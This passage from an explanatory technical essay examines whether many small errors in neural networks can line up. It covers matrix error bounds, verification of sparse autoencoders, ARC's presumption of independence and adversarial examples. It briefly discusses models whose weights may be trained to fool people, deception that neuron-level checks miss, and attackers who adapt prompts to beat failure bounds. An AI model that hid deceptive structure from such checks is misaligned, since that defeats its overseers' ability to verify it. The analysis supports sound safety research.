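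Gross and colleagues traced much of this loss to small errors with no apparent structure. The attention scores come from a product of four matrices, and one simple pattern, in which larger numbers get higher scores, accounts for nearly all of that product. They removed this pattern and other simple structure from each matrix, then asked how much the remaining error could change the difference between two scores. The table gives the answers for one network.

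| How they calculated the error | Largest difference |
|---|---|
| Exactly | 1.85 |
| From the largest singular value of the multiplied-out error | 10.7 |
| From the largest singular value of each matrix | 43 |
| From the sizes of entries, one matrix at a time | 97 |
| From the Frobenius norm of each matrix | 2,732 |

A matrix's largest singular value is the most it can stretch any vector. Multiplying the four matrices' largest singular values gives a valid bound, but the actual stretch reaches it only if the vector each matrix stretches most comes out pointing in the direction the next matrix stretches most. The leftover matrices look like noise, so this alignment is very unlikely, and the bound is 23 times too high. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, takes less computation but gives a bound almost 1,500 times too high.

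The looseness matters because the score rises by only about 7 from one number to the next. An error of 1.85 is too small to reverse the order of two neighbouring numbers. An error of 43 could cancel the score difference between numbers that are six apart, and an error of 2,732 would exceed the whole range of scores.

The problem would be much worse in a deeper network. A factor of 23 over four matrices is about 2.2 per matrix, and at that rate the bound for 100 matrices would be about $10^{34}$ times too high. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up. They suggest replacing worst-case proofs with estimates for typical cases.

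### Attempts on language models

*Compact Proofs* required people to write a proof strategy for one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to produce such proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with one set of features. If $\varepsilon_\ell$ bounds the error after layer $\ell$, then

$$\varepsilon_\ell \le K_\ell\,\varepsilon_{\ell-1} + \delta_\ell,$$

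where $K_\ell$ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference and $\delta_\ell$ is the new error at that layer. Suppose every layer can double a difference and adds an error of 0.1. The bound after ten layers is about 102, although the new errors add up to only 1. The paper obtains useful bounds for individual MLP layers of a small story-writing model but none for the whole model.

Its calculation keeps the largest feature's contribution to each neuron and bounds the effect of all the others by their absolute values. With an ordinary crosscoder, the largest feature supplied 30% of the total absolute contribution on average. A training penalty raised this to 80% and increased the reconstruction error by about 20%. When one feature dominates, the others contribute less in total, so the worst-case bound is tighter.

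The 30% and 80% figures describe ordinary inputs, so they don't measure the largest term's share of the excess in a failure. The penalty changed only the crosscoder, not the language model, so the higher figure reflects a different choice of components.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) bounded how far sparse autoencoders and similar networks can deviate from the language model they imitate when someone rewords the input. They built a continuous region of activations around each sentence to cover its rewordings, then used a verification program to bound the largest error within the region. For an early layer of GPT-2, the program certified that no entry of the autoencoder's reconstruction was off by more than 1. The bounds were larger in later layers. Adversarial attacks also found larger errors there, so the increase does not come only from loose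 bounds.

Retraining one autoencoder with the verification in mind reduced its certified error by about 90%. But the program could guarantee for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that they would stay among the strongest after rewording. It also analysed each layer separately, because current verifiers cannot handle the full model.

### Presuming independence

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes a default for cases where proof is too hard. If we know nothing about how $X$ and $Y$ are related, we estimate $E[XY]$ as $E[X]\,E[Y]$. We revise the estimate if someone finds a reason to think $X$ and $Y$ are related.

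Their main example is the number of twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two. A random number up to $N$ is prime with probability about $1/\ln N$. If we assume that $x$ and $x+2$ are prime independently, both are prime with probability about $1/\ln^2 N$. This ignores known relationships, such as that $x+2$ must be odd if $x$ is an odd prime. Accounting for all of them raises the estimate by about 30%. The same reasoning would predict infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by one, which is completely wrong because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

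Under the presumption, we use the Hoeffding figure for the 10,000 errors unless there is evidence that the errors are correlated. QLD does something similar when it treats two parts of an activation vector as independent. The result is then an estimate that a new argument can overturn, even if the formula behind it is a proven inequality.

Christiano and colleagues want an algorithm that takes a question and a set of arguments and returns a best estimate. They list several properties it should have, such as ignoring irrelevant arguments, but know of no algorithm with all of them. They also expect that a valid argument can sometimes make an estimate worse. In a safety case, someone could therefore mislead by choosing which valid arguments to present.

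The presumption is more convincing if large departures from independence always have a discoverable reason. The mathematician Timothy Gowers expressed the general idea as a no-coincidence principle, which is that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason. Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which map different inputs to different outputs.

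A circuit with 30 input bits and 30 output bits has about a million inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random permutation, each of these has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,000 such outputs. The chance of getting none is roughly $e^{-1024}$, or $10^{-445}$. The conjecture is that whenever a circuit has none, a reasonably short piece of advice lets a fast program recognise that the circuit has unusual structure. To rule out a program that accepts everything, the conjecture also requires that for 99% of random circuits, no advice makes the program accept.

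If something similar is true of neural networks, thousands of small errors that regularly line up should leave evidence in the weights. But the conjecture is only about whether the advice exists, and finding it could still be infeasible. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* allows the explanation of a network to be as large as the network itself and incomprehensible to people, as long as an algorithm can use it.

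Some coincidences also need no explanation. In a comment on the conjecture, Hilton points out that ten bits can specify about 1,000 possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance of occurring, around ten will occur by luck. Similarly, a researcher who searches a billion combinations of features should expect to find about one alignment with a probability of one in a billion.

### Training and selection can create a conspiracy

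The main objection to presuming independence is that each step of gradient descent adjusts a network's weights together to lower the loss. Thousands of tiny adjustments can therefore shift the output in the same direction, even though no single weight changes much.

This coordination can also make errors cancel, as two inputs to one feature did in the one-layer language model described earlier. Assuming independence is then too pessimistic, but it is too optimistic if an unusual kind of prompt reverses the correlation. If two inputs each have variance 1, the variance of their sum is 0.02 at a correlation of −0.99, 2 if they are independent, and 3.98 at a correlation of 0.99.

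Safety testing can also raise the share of failures caused by many weak features. Suppose there are 100 possible failures, of which 90 are each caused by one strong feature and 10 are each caused by many weak ones. If testing removes 95% of the first group but only 10% of the second, an average of 4.5 failures remain in the first group and 9 in the second. Two-thirds of the remaining failures then come from many weak features, compared with a tenth before testing.

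Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* argues that examining neurons one at a time can't rule out deception, because deception depends on how the parts interact. It proposes breaking a network into simple pieces that can't "conspire", which in practice means looking for terms that appear uncorrelated.

Its author accepts that training has heavily optimised a model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that reading its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If training could produce weights like that, analysing the finished network would be hopeless. The author proposes watching the whole training process and recording new structure as it appears, but says that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example.

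The existing theory doesn't cover trained networks. Wu and colleagues can run their cumulant method on any set of weights, but their theorem guarantees accuracy only on average over random weights, as the network becomes very wide.

### Chosen inputs

A person can also line up small effects by choosing the input. Consider a linear score $\sum_i w_i x_i$, and suppose that each input $x_i$ may change by an amount $e$ in either direction. If the signs of the changes are random, the score typically changes by about

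$$e\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

An adversary who knows the weights can match the sign of every change to the sign of its weight and raise the score by

$$e\sum_i |w_i|.$$

For $n$ weights of equal size, the adversary's change is $\sqrt n$ times as large as the typical change from random signs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, so the ratio is about 388. Random signs would produce the adversary's pattern with probability $2^{-150{,}528}$. In the earlier example, an adversary who controlled all 10,000 errors could make them total 100 every time, and Hoeffding's inequality would give no protection.

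If the whole score came from a single weight, the ratio would be 1, and choosing the signs deliberately would be barely better than choosing them at random. An adversary therefore gains the most from coordinated small changes when the network combines many small contributions.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) used this calculation to explain why tiny changes to an image can make a classifier give the wrong answer. An ordinary 8-bit image doesn't record differences smaller than 1/255 of the full brightness range, so a sensible classifier should ignore changes that small. But the effects of many such changes add up in a linear score. Earlier explanations attributed these errors to neural networks being highly nonlinear, whereas this one required only linear behaviour and many inputs.

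*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) later challenged this explanation, which it described as generally accepted at the time. The paper proposed instead that the boundary between classes is tilted so that it passes close to the data.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a network is approximately linear around an image. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, and the researchers computed exactly where it switches from one piece to another along a line between two inputs. Ordinary images and their adversarial versions lay on different pieces, and the network switched pieces more often in the adversarial direction than in a random one. This contradicts the assumption, but it does not show that one large change caused the errors, since the attack still made small changes to many pixels.

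An attacker cannot make arbitrarily small changes to text, but changing one word can alter many activations. When Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word with a synonym, only about 8 or 9 of GPT-2's 20 strongest features remained in the top 20 in the layer with the least overlap. GPT-2's predicted next token changed in 21% of these cases.

A bound for random prompts can cover an attacker who only draws more prompts from the same distribution. If the failure probability is below $10^{-9}$ per prompt, the probability that at least one of a million attempts succeeds is below 0.1%. But an attacker who uses the model's weights or earlier answers to improve each prompt no longer draws from that distribution, so the bound does not apply.
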